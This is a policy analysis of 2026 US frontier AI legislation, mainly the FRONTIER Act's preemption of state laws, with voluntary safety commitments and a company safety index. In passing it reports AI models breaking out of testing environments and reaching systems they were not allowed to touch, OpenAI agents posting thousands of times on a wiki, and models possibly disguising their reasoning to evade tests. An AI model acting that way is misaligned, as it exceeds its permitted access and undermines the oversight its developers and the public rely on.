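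The administration has applied the most pressure to Colorado, whose 2024 AI law dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems rather than catastrophic risk. xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on whether the federal government was right. The suits may have contributed to the change, but their effect is hard to isolate because the state's own politicians had already been trying to rewrite the law. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal system of regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

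### The two bills of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, seeking comments before its formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan joined because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the two sponsors' argument that AI policy will last only "if it's written by both parties".

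The draft proposed transparency and incident-reporting duties, outside assessment of developers and $100 million a year for CAISI. In exchange, it would have barred state laws on model development for three years. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a bipartisan letter against the preemption clause.

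On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with four more sponsors, for a total of three from each party. They kept the draft's provisions on frontier models and dropped its titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the same day. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

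The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
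| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. King points out that a research venture could therefore spend well over $10 billion on development and stay out of the top tier because it had nothing to sell yet. With less than $50 million in revenue, it would also stay out of the middle tier and would not need a safety framework. King would place a developer in the higher tier if it met either test.

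The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If researchers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models unless Congress amended it.

### Federal duties in exchange for state silence

In 2025, the lack of federal safety rules was a problem for supporters of preemption, because opponents could accurately say that removing state laws would leave developers with no comparable American rules to follow. By 2026, supporters could offer to create federal rules in exchange for preemption. Obernolte could agree to federal duties that Democrats wanted and could not otherwise get through a Republican Congress, and in return Trahan could agree to displace state laws, which was the main thing Republicans and many developers wanted from her party. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party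 could expect to pass its part of such a deal alone.

On 6 July, between the two bills, Illinois enacted its frontier AI law, which requires audits. That strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position, because each new state law gives developers another set of rules to avoid, and so a reason to accept more requirements in a federal law that would replace them.

This kind of bargaining can also delay rules that both sides like. Members of Congress who want preemption lose leverage if they vote for federal incident reporting on its own, as do members who want incident reporting if they vote for preemption alone. Both groups may prefer to wait for a package, even though the federal government receives no mandatory incident reports in the meantime.

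As written, the July bill would impose fairly strict federal requirements in exchange for preempting state rules. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. No state law yet in force requires an outside audit or an outside judgment that a developer's precautions are adequate. The bill would also create an emergency power to halt a model, which no state has.

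States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in to receive developers' reports could sue for the federal penalties, in most cases after notifying the US Attorney General. If the US Attorney General sued first, the state could not bring its own case over the same violations while the federal one was pending.

The June text protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, but the July bill has no whistleblower section. Bullock thought the June protection added little because it left out employees who warn of a serious danger that breaks no law. California and Illinois protect some of those employees, and those state protections would probably remain in force under the July bill, which displaces state rules on only three subjects.

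### What "specifically regulating" would have displaced

The June draft would have stopped states from establishing, continuing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including setting training objectives, training the model, and evaluating whether it meets the thresholds for release. The clause covered models of every size, although the draft's federal transparency duties applied only to frontier developers. It exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws about activities "upon or after" deployment.

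No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so Bullock compares it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. A federal law that displaces state laws "relating to" a subject is very broad, since a state law can relate to a subject merely by referring to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law on commercial email, displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate such email, so courts look at what the text of the state law covers. "Specifically regulating" is somewhere between these two phrases in breadth.

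Bullock expects courts to look past the wording of a state law to its practical effect. The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk when slaughtered. The Supreme Court held that California could not enforce the sales ban against slaughterhouses, because it effectively regulated how they handled such animals. Otherwise a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced some other way.

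The same reasoning could apply to Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which regulates companies that operate chatbots and which Bullock considers an uncertain case. The law's validity could depend on whether filtering a chatbot's replies works well enough for an operator to comply without retraining the model.

A narrower reading has some support. Bullock concedes that the meat statute used broader language than the June draft. The draft's findings also describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a court should consider a law's target as well as its effects. But a state legislature could not have relied on a court adopting this reading, and a developer that disliked a chatbot law would have had a plausible lawsuit.

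### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill no longer uses development as a category. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification related to catastrophic risk, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on a state's own purchases.

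The table below applies both clauses to particular state laws. The June entries for Texas, Idaho, Colorado and California's training-data law follow Bullock, and the other entries are based on the wording of the bills.

| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and audits in California, New York and Illinois | Displaced | Displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws |
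| Incident reports about models already on sale | Uncertain | Displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws |
| Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | Probably survives | Survives |
| Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Almost certainly displaced | Survives |
| California's law on disclosing training data (AB 2013) | Almost certainly displaced | Probably survives |
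| Colorado's replacement AI law (SB 189) | Almost certainly displaced | Probably survives |
| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Uncertain | Probably survives |
| A future ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Uncertain | Not expressly displaced |

The new clause in the July bill would displace a rule requiring disclosures about training only if the disclosures relate to catastrophic risk. California's training-data law, for example, has other purposes.

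The word "new" could be read in two ways. It might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal bill passes, in which case SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois would survive. It might instead mean any obligation beyond those in the federal bill, in which case all three laws would largely be preempted. The second reading better fits the sponsors' stated aim of a uniform national standard, which would fail if the three state laws survived. King, who supports the bill, describes it as preempting "new state rules", which fits the first reading. Congress could remove the ambiguity by naming the laws it means to displace.

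The bill's clause on incident reporting is broader than its clauses on transparency and auditing. Those clauses are tied to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model. The incident clause covers safety or security incidents involving "an AI model", with no minimum size. A state might therefore be unable to require incident reports from the maker of a smaller model, even though that company would owe no reports to the federal government. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to frontier AI.

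The definition of catastrophic risk may leave states some room to regulate transparency and auditing. If a dangerous model fell below 10^26 operations, the Commerce Department could not lower the federal threshold to cover it, but a state could arguably require its developer to publish a safety framework.

States could also still try to regulate conduct directly. A ban on unsafe releases, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later removed, falls outside the categories of transparency, auditing and incident reporting, as does a minimum standard for protecting model weights. A license to release a model does not, because the bill's auditing clause expressly covers requirements to obtain approval before release. A direct ban would also carry some legal risk. If a licensed assessor had found a developer's precautions adequate under federal law and a state still forbade the model's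 release, the developer could argue that the state was obstructing the federal scheme, much as Honda did in *Geier*.

### Bullock's objection and the answer to it

Bullock thought the June draft's federal duties were the best anyone had proposed, but judged the whole draft "net-negative as written", mainly because it would block future state laws. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and Bullock expected them to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. The draft's three-year bar would have covered those years. If Congress renewed the bar without strengthening the duties, a framework designed in 2026 could have stayed in place indefinitely. Bullock also thought it made no political sense to displace strongly supported child safety laws in exchange for a bill that contained no child safety rules.

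Bullock said it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to replace state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to this. It leaves child safety and privacy laws alone, and it lets states respond to new dangers with most kinds of rules that go beyond disclosure and auditing. Bullock has since called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

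The exchange is still uneven in some respects. The June draft's bar on state laws and its system of outside assessment would both have expired after three years, so both sides would have had to renegotiate. The July bar has no end date. If the federal rules on auditing turned out to be too weak, states could not strengthen them without permission from Congress. The bill does require the Commerce Department to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, which gives regulators a regular chance to update them.

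The bill's bar on state laws would also take effect before its requirements for developers. The bar has no separate start date, so it would apply from enactment, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. If the word "new" does not protect existing laws, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement a year before the federal one began. The strictest duty, which would require very large developers to have an IVO, could start even later. It would begin at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first IVO with room for clients, and would never begin if the department licensed none.

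The value of the trade depends on officials who may not want to carry it out. Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns, though some of his cabinet colleagues had begun to take them more seriously. Congress could reduce the risk by delaying preemption on each subject until the matching federal duty was in force. Trahan's November revision would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but it would lose much of the uniformity that Obernolte and the White House have sought.

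## The case for a national minimum that states may exceed

Supporters of a federal floor want Congress to impose safety duties on frontier developers and leave states free to impose stricter ones. They note that Congress has imposed no such duties, while three states have. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call in June that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" against technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. He called the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act a "generational mistake" and said the act would turn the existing state floor into a federal ceiling.

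Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The complaint was fair on child safety, for which the draft had no rules, but the draft did include federal duties on catastrophic risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed a more lenient test, that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. A ceiling could pass that test if the federal duties were strong enough.

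State officials make the same case. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests". Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said Illinois would not wait for Congress. The bill had support from both parties. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that it passed the Illinois House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The state legislators' letter opposing preemption in the June draft was also bipartisan.

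Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so their rules work as a national standard in practice. Supporters of a single federal standard object to this because voters in the other 47 states have no say in those rules. A federal minimum would not resolve that objection, because the strictest large state could still set the rule for everyone.

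EPIC, a civil liberties group, has focused mainly on who has the authority to preempt state law. Its president, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that President Trump had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. That argument applies to an executive order but not to an act of Congress. EPIC has also called the White House's March framework "light on protection" and complained that Colorado's replacement AI law dropped many safety and testing requirements.

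### How much preemption floor supporters would accept

On 16 September, 20 organizations asked the Senate's leaders for a strong federal floor in a letter that ARI (2026) published. They included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual. The signatories also asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They urged Congress to preserve the states' right to add further rules.

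ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further toward a compromise than the letter does. It accepts federal preemption of state rules on a few subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risk and accrediting evaluators, but only after Congress enacts a framework with mandatory government standards, evaluation before release, independent checks and a clear procedure for restricting a dangerous model. Compliance with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

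States would also keep their full authority after the federal framework was enacted, until it was in operation. This would fix a defect in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would bar state laws at least a year before large developers had to publish a federal framework.

ARI's conditions would therefore allow a narrow federal limit on state rules about catastrophic risk, roughly like the one in the July bill. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether that bill's federal duties are strong enough to justify the limit. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

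### The argument from future laws

Supporters of a national minimum want to protect more than the three existing state laws, which the FRONTIER Act would replace with duties that are stricter in several respects. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm by blocking the stronger laws that states would otherwise pass by 2029 than by displacing existing ones. He argues that legislators meant the first three statutes as a foundation, and that measures with no chance in 2026 will become possible as the risks grow harder to deny. A federal limit on state rules enacted now would block those measures before anyone had written them, so the loss is easy to overlook.

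The recent pace of state legislation gives this argument some support. California enacted its law in September 2025 without an audit requirement, and Illinois included one in its own law a little over nine months later. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that the next step should be for outside evaluators to judge the risks a model poses and whether it is ready for release. Under the Illinois law, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework even if the resulting model was still dangerous.

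The strongest state proposals have failed so far. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York removed its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and California cut the audit requirement from SB 53. Illinois passed its bill with support from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its success shows that states can pass rules those companies will accept, but it is much weaker evidence that states could pass rules the companies opposed.

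Those defeats all came before the incidents of summer 2026, and opinion on AI regulation has changed quickly in the past. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before political opinion turned against regulation. Bullock's forecast could easily be too optimistic about the states, but his argument requires only a reasonable chance that one large state will pass a valuable law that Congress would not. One such law could change how a developer treats a model everywhere.

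The same reach makes a bad state law more harmful. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how California is implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A national minimum protects only against state rules that are too weak. If a state hurriedly required a useless test, developers would have to run it until the legislature dropped the requirement or a court blocked it.

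How much states lose under a ceiling also depends on its breadth. The July bill's ceiling is narrower than the June draft's, so a state could still try to ban unsafe releases or require a "kill switch" of the kind Governor Hochul has mentioned. But Wisor's proposal clearly falls within the July bill's auditing clause. Federal law would provide something similar through IVOs, but only for the largest developers, and Illinois could not extend the requirement to others.

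### Whether a ceiling could keep up

One reply is that Congress can put an end date on preemption, as the June draft did. If Congress had passed that draft at the end of 2026, states would have regained their powers at the end of 2029. But the draft barred states from establishing laws on model development as well as from enforcing them, so they would not have had new laws ready by then. A legislature might have passed one in spring 2030, and if it gave companies the 18 months that Illinois allowed before its audits begin, the new duties would have started in late 2031.

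A sunset clause can also remove federal protections. Roll Call reported that under the June draft, CAISI's authorities would also have expired after three years. If Congress had not agreed on a renewal, states would have regained the power to regulate just as the main federal body for evaluating models lost its legal basis. Congress could avoid this by letting the bar on state laws expire while making the federal duties permanent, but supporters of preemption would have little reason to accept that.

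The July bill has no end date, and its supporters argue instead that it can adapt. King argues that the bill avoids writing technical standards into law. IVOs would assess whether each very large developer's framework was adequate and could expect more of developers as models and safety methods changed. A June FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described these private bodies as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Commerce Department could also update its minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation.

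Review by IVOs is a good answer to the worry that detailed technical rules would go out of date. An assessor who learned of a new way for models to evade monitoring could ask about it at the next review, without waiting for Congress. But assessors can only apply the duties that the statute creates, so they could not, for example, extend the law to smaller developers or protect whistleblowers. The Commerce Department could not do so alone either. Bullock warns that courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that stretch the powers Congress gave them, so a federal regulator might need a new statute to deal with a danger that the 2026 text did not anticipate.

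Flexible rules can also become weaker. A Commerce Secretary who doubted that AI posed serious risks could set low minimum requirements and license undemanding assessors. According to Trahan's FAQ, the June draft guarded against federal inaction by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That would help if the Justice Department neglected a violation, but not if the standard itself were weak, because the states would be enforcing the same standard. If the federal standard were a floor, a state could respond by passing a stronger one.

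### The two proposals of 19 November

Two groups of House members endorsed a national minimum on the same day. Trahan released a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Neither group published a bill that a court or a company could interpret.

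| Proposal | What its sponsors have published | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Full bill text | Bars "new substantive obligations" on three subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November revision | Section-by-section summary | More protective laws stand; weaker ones give way |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | States may adopt stronger protections |

In July, a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the ceiling as matching "the governance functions the Act occupies", meaning that states would lose power only over subjects the federal law covered. The November summary instead calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, promised that full text would follow. Until it does, the only complete text of the act is the version the House referred to committee in July, which includes the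 ceiling.

Trahan's revision raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The answer matters for California's law, which is weaker than the July bill in one respect and stronger in another. California allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while the July bill allows 72 hours. But California requires a safety framework from any frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue. The July bill requires one only if the developer has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. If Trahan keeps those thresholds, a company with $600 million in revenue and $400 million in AI spending would need a safety framework under California's law but not under the federal bill.

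A court could compare the state and federal laws as a whole or provision by provision. Federal law uses both methods in other fields. Federal health privacy rules preserve individual provisions of state law that are "more stringent" than the federal ones. The Clean Air Act requires California's emission standards for new cars to be at least as protective as the federal standards "in the aggregate". For AI, a provision-by-provision test would preserve more state rules but leave developers with a more complicated mix of state and federal duties.

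Some rules would be hard to rank under either method. If a state required developers to publish full results from tests of dangerous capabilities, the public would learn more about the risks, but the results might also help people who wanted to exploit them. Trahan could reduce the uncertainty by naming the existing state laws that would survive and by having an agency or a court settle later disputes before companies had to comply.

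The SAFE AI Act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also create civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in outsiders to check developers' work and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text and working with the relevant committees. Their announcement does not specify how the bill would treat a state law that was stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

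Maloy's support matters because most Republicans who want federal AI legislation have wanted it to override state rules. A Republican whose state has its own plans for AI regulation has a reason to favor a national minimum instead, but one cosponsor is weak evidence that many others will follow.

### How the incidents and the midterms changed the bargaining

In June, Trahan accepted broad preemption to get a bipartisan bill. Advocates pressured her at home, where ARI ran advertisements urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation.

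The summer's incidents made the dangers more concrete. When Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, responded to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by seeking new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September.

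The September letter cited these incidents, along with accounts from several whistleblowers, as reasons for binding federal standards. The incidents support federal duties more directly than they support a floor, because a strict ceiling could also require developers to contain their models. But they do make it riskier to set fixed limits on regulation now, because the July bill was already facing calls for changes a month after it was introduced.

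The midterm elections strengthened congressional supporters of a national minimum. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, so they will control the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. Trahan needed a Republican partner to give a bill any realistic chance in the current House, but in the next one she can seek a majority largely within her own party. Smith notes that AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign, so the result does not show that voters chose a particular approach to it.

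Democrats will still need Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate. President Trump remains opposed to strong AI regulation and could veto a bill, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Senate has not passed any frontier AI legislation, but ARI reported in September that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider some within weeks. Senate leaders of both parties were also receiving appeals that month over what a federal framework should look like.

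If the two sides cannot agree, state laws stay in force unless courts strike them down, and states can keep adding to them. Supporters of a federal minimum can accept that outcome more easily than companies and Republicans who want one national standard, which improves the supporters' bargaining position. But they would still lack the federal duties they have asked for. Bullock warns that without a statute, the executive branch will handle dangerous models case by case, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June. By holding out, supporters would also forgo the clearer government powers and fairer process for developers that a federal minimum would provide.

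## The case for voluntary commitments and existing law

Some opponents of state AI laws do not want federal safety duties either, at least for now. They would rely on what frontier developers do voluntarily and on laws that already bind every company. The Trump administration came close to this position in its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

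Supporters' best argument is that requiring developers to test for a danger helps only if the tests can find it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains why tests for misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended, are still unreliable. Short tests may miss behavior that appears only during a long task or after repeated prompting. Researchers also rely on a model's visible reasoning, which future models may learn to omit or disguise. If Congress wrote the tests used in 2026 into law, a company could pass them all, release a dangerous model, and point to its compliance when something went wrong.

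Incident reporting is also at an early stage, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body. It warned in May that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A rule based on that confusion could produce reports too broad for anyone to act on. The forum saw the early stage as a chance to design the system properly from the start, and did not conclude that governments should wait.

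Legislatures have also had to revise their AI laws quickly. New York amended the RAISE Act nine months before its effective date, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a milder one. A company can rewrite its own safety framework in weeks if researchers discover a new danger.

Developers have commercial reasons to be careful, since a disaster could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies, notes that some models have crossed the companies' own thresholds for being too dangerous to release without restrictions. Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, although no law required it to.

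The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can demand concessions from companies that need its approval to earn revenue from them. The first concessions might serve the public, but an administration could later use the same leverage to restrict speech. This is a serious objection to government approval of models, but a much weaker one to a duty to publish a framework or report an incident, because neither lets an official hold up a release.

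### What existing law covers

The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It names three federal statutes, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Private plaintiffs are also using existing law. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm.

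Consumer law can make voluntary promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, so the commission could pursue a company that advertised a safeguard it did not have, although companies can avoid that risk by promising less.

The criminal statutes generally require intent or knowledge. They clearly cover a thief who uses a model to break into a hospital's network, but probably not a developer whose model breaks out during a test when nobody meant it to. Negligence law might apply to that developer once someone had been harmed. None of these laws requires a company to test a model beforehand or report the results to the government.

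### What developers do without a mandate

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write safety frameworks, more than a year before California required them. Of the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a framework, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so these documents are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers under four headings: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said it published the document in May to show how its practices matched California's law and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included internal practices that went beyond the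 law.

OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team that August and gave the team's work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. OpenAI could do this without asking anyone, as it could with any practice the law does not require. The change doesn't prove that OpenAI now does less safety work.

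Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how it wants them to behave, neither of which SB 53 requires. Several companies let CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test their models by agreement. The American public may learn little from these tests, because the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

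Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information with each other about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The agreement is limited to national security and public safety risks.

OpenAI took a further step in September 2026, after outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behavior.

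OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared eleven days after that admission. It explains how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behavior, and includes six reports covering the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for raising safety issues inside the company.

In the six reports, OpenAI published information that no American statute had clearly required it to disclose. But OpenAI wrote the criteria and can change them. Discussing recent containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, where Bullock also works, said that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants reporting to be mandatory and authorities to be able to investigate serious incidents.

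### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its index in July. Its staff used public documents and a 35-question survey to collect evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Grades range from 0 points for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

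| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
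| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The two areas missing from the table are current harms and information sharing. "Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The differences between companies ranked next to each other mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as much as carelessness. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute. A company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who opposes such a ban has reason to discount that part of the score.

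The index's description of what each company has and lacks is more useful than its grades, because readers can weigh the description without accepting the grades.

### What the companies have not put in place

The table below covers the five companies with published frameworks, as of 3 June 2026.

| Company | Outside audit | Authority to stop a release | Outside testing before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
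| Anthropic | Framework promises outside audits; one reviewer found no independent audit of its safety tests | Thresholds are qualitative; a pause depends partly on competitors | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Uses outside testers, but offers them payment | Leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group | Finished only after a period of broad internal use |
| Google DeepMind | No audit mechanism | Unclear which body could halt a release without executives' consent | Not disclosed, though its framework covers internal use |
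| Meta | No audit mechanism for its framework | Thresholds undisclosed; framework gives the board no power over releases | Not disclosed |
| xAI | No audit or oversight body | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision | Not disclosed |

OpenAI looks worst in the last column partly because it was the only company to answer. Its answer matters because a model that a company uses widely in-house can cause harm before any customer sees it. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks might give state officials some of the missing information, but the public cannot read them.

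None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. Such a trial compares people with and without a model's help to measure how much the model adds to their ability to do something dangerous.

The index could not assess whether companies protect their model weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, because companies rarely publish the details. Reviewers did credit Google DeepMind with matching its security measures to levels developed by RAND, a research organization. This gives the company a scale for judging its defenses but doesn't show that they would stop an attack. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a company's security would help thieves. A confidential inspection could avoid that problem, but a company that relies on voluntary commitments can decline one.

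### The pledges that companies have weakened

Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

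The rationale for these revisions is competition. A company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful, and one of them may build the dangerous model anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it counts against relying on voluntary commitments. If no company can stop while others continue, a promise to stop will fail when it matters. A federal law could bind all American developers, though not Chinese ones.

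Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept part of this reasoning. Both said in 2026 that the industry should be able to slow down or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favor of a pause. But each would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger the pause or who would judge compliance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

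### xAI and the limits of a disclosure law

xAI provides a useful test of what California's law can achieve, because it publishes a framework but appears to have little behind it. As Bullock noted, this "barebones" document nonetheless satisfies SB 53. The index found some useful threat modeling and risk thresholds in it, and graded xAI's framework a D, above the companies that had published nothing. But reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no data on whether xAI's models could speed up AI research, a capability that other leading developers test for. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

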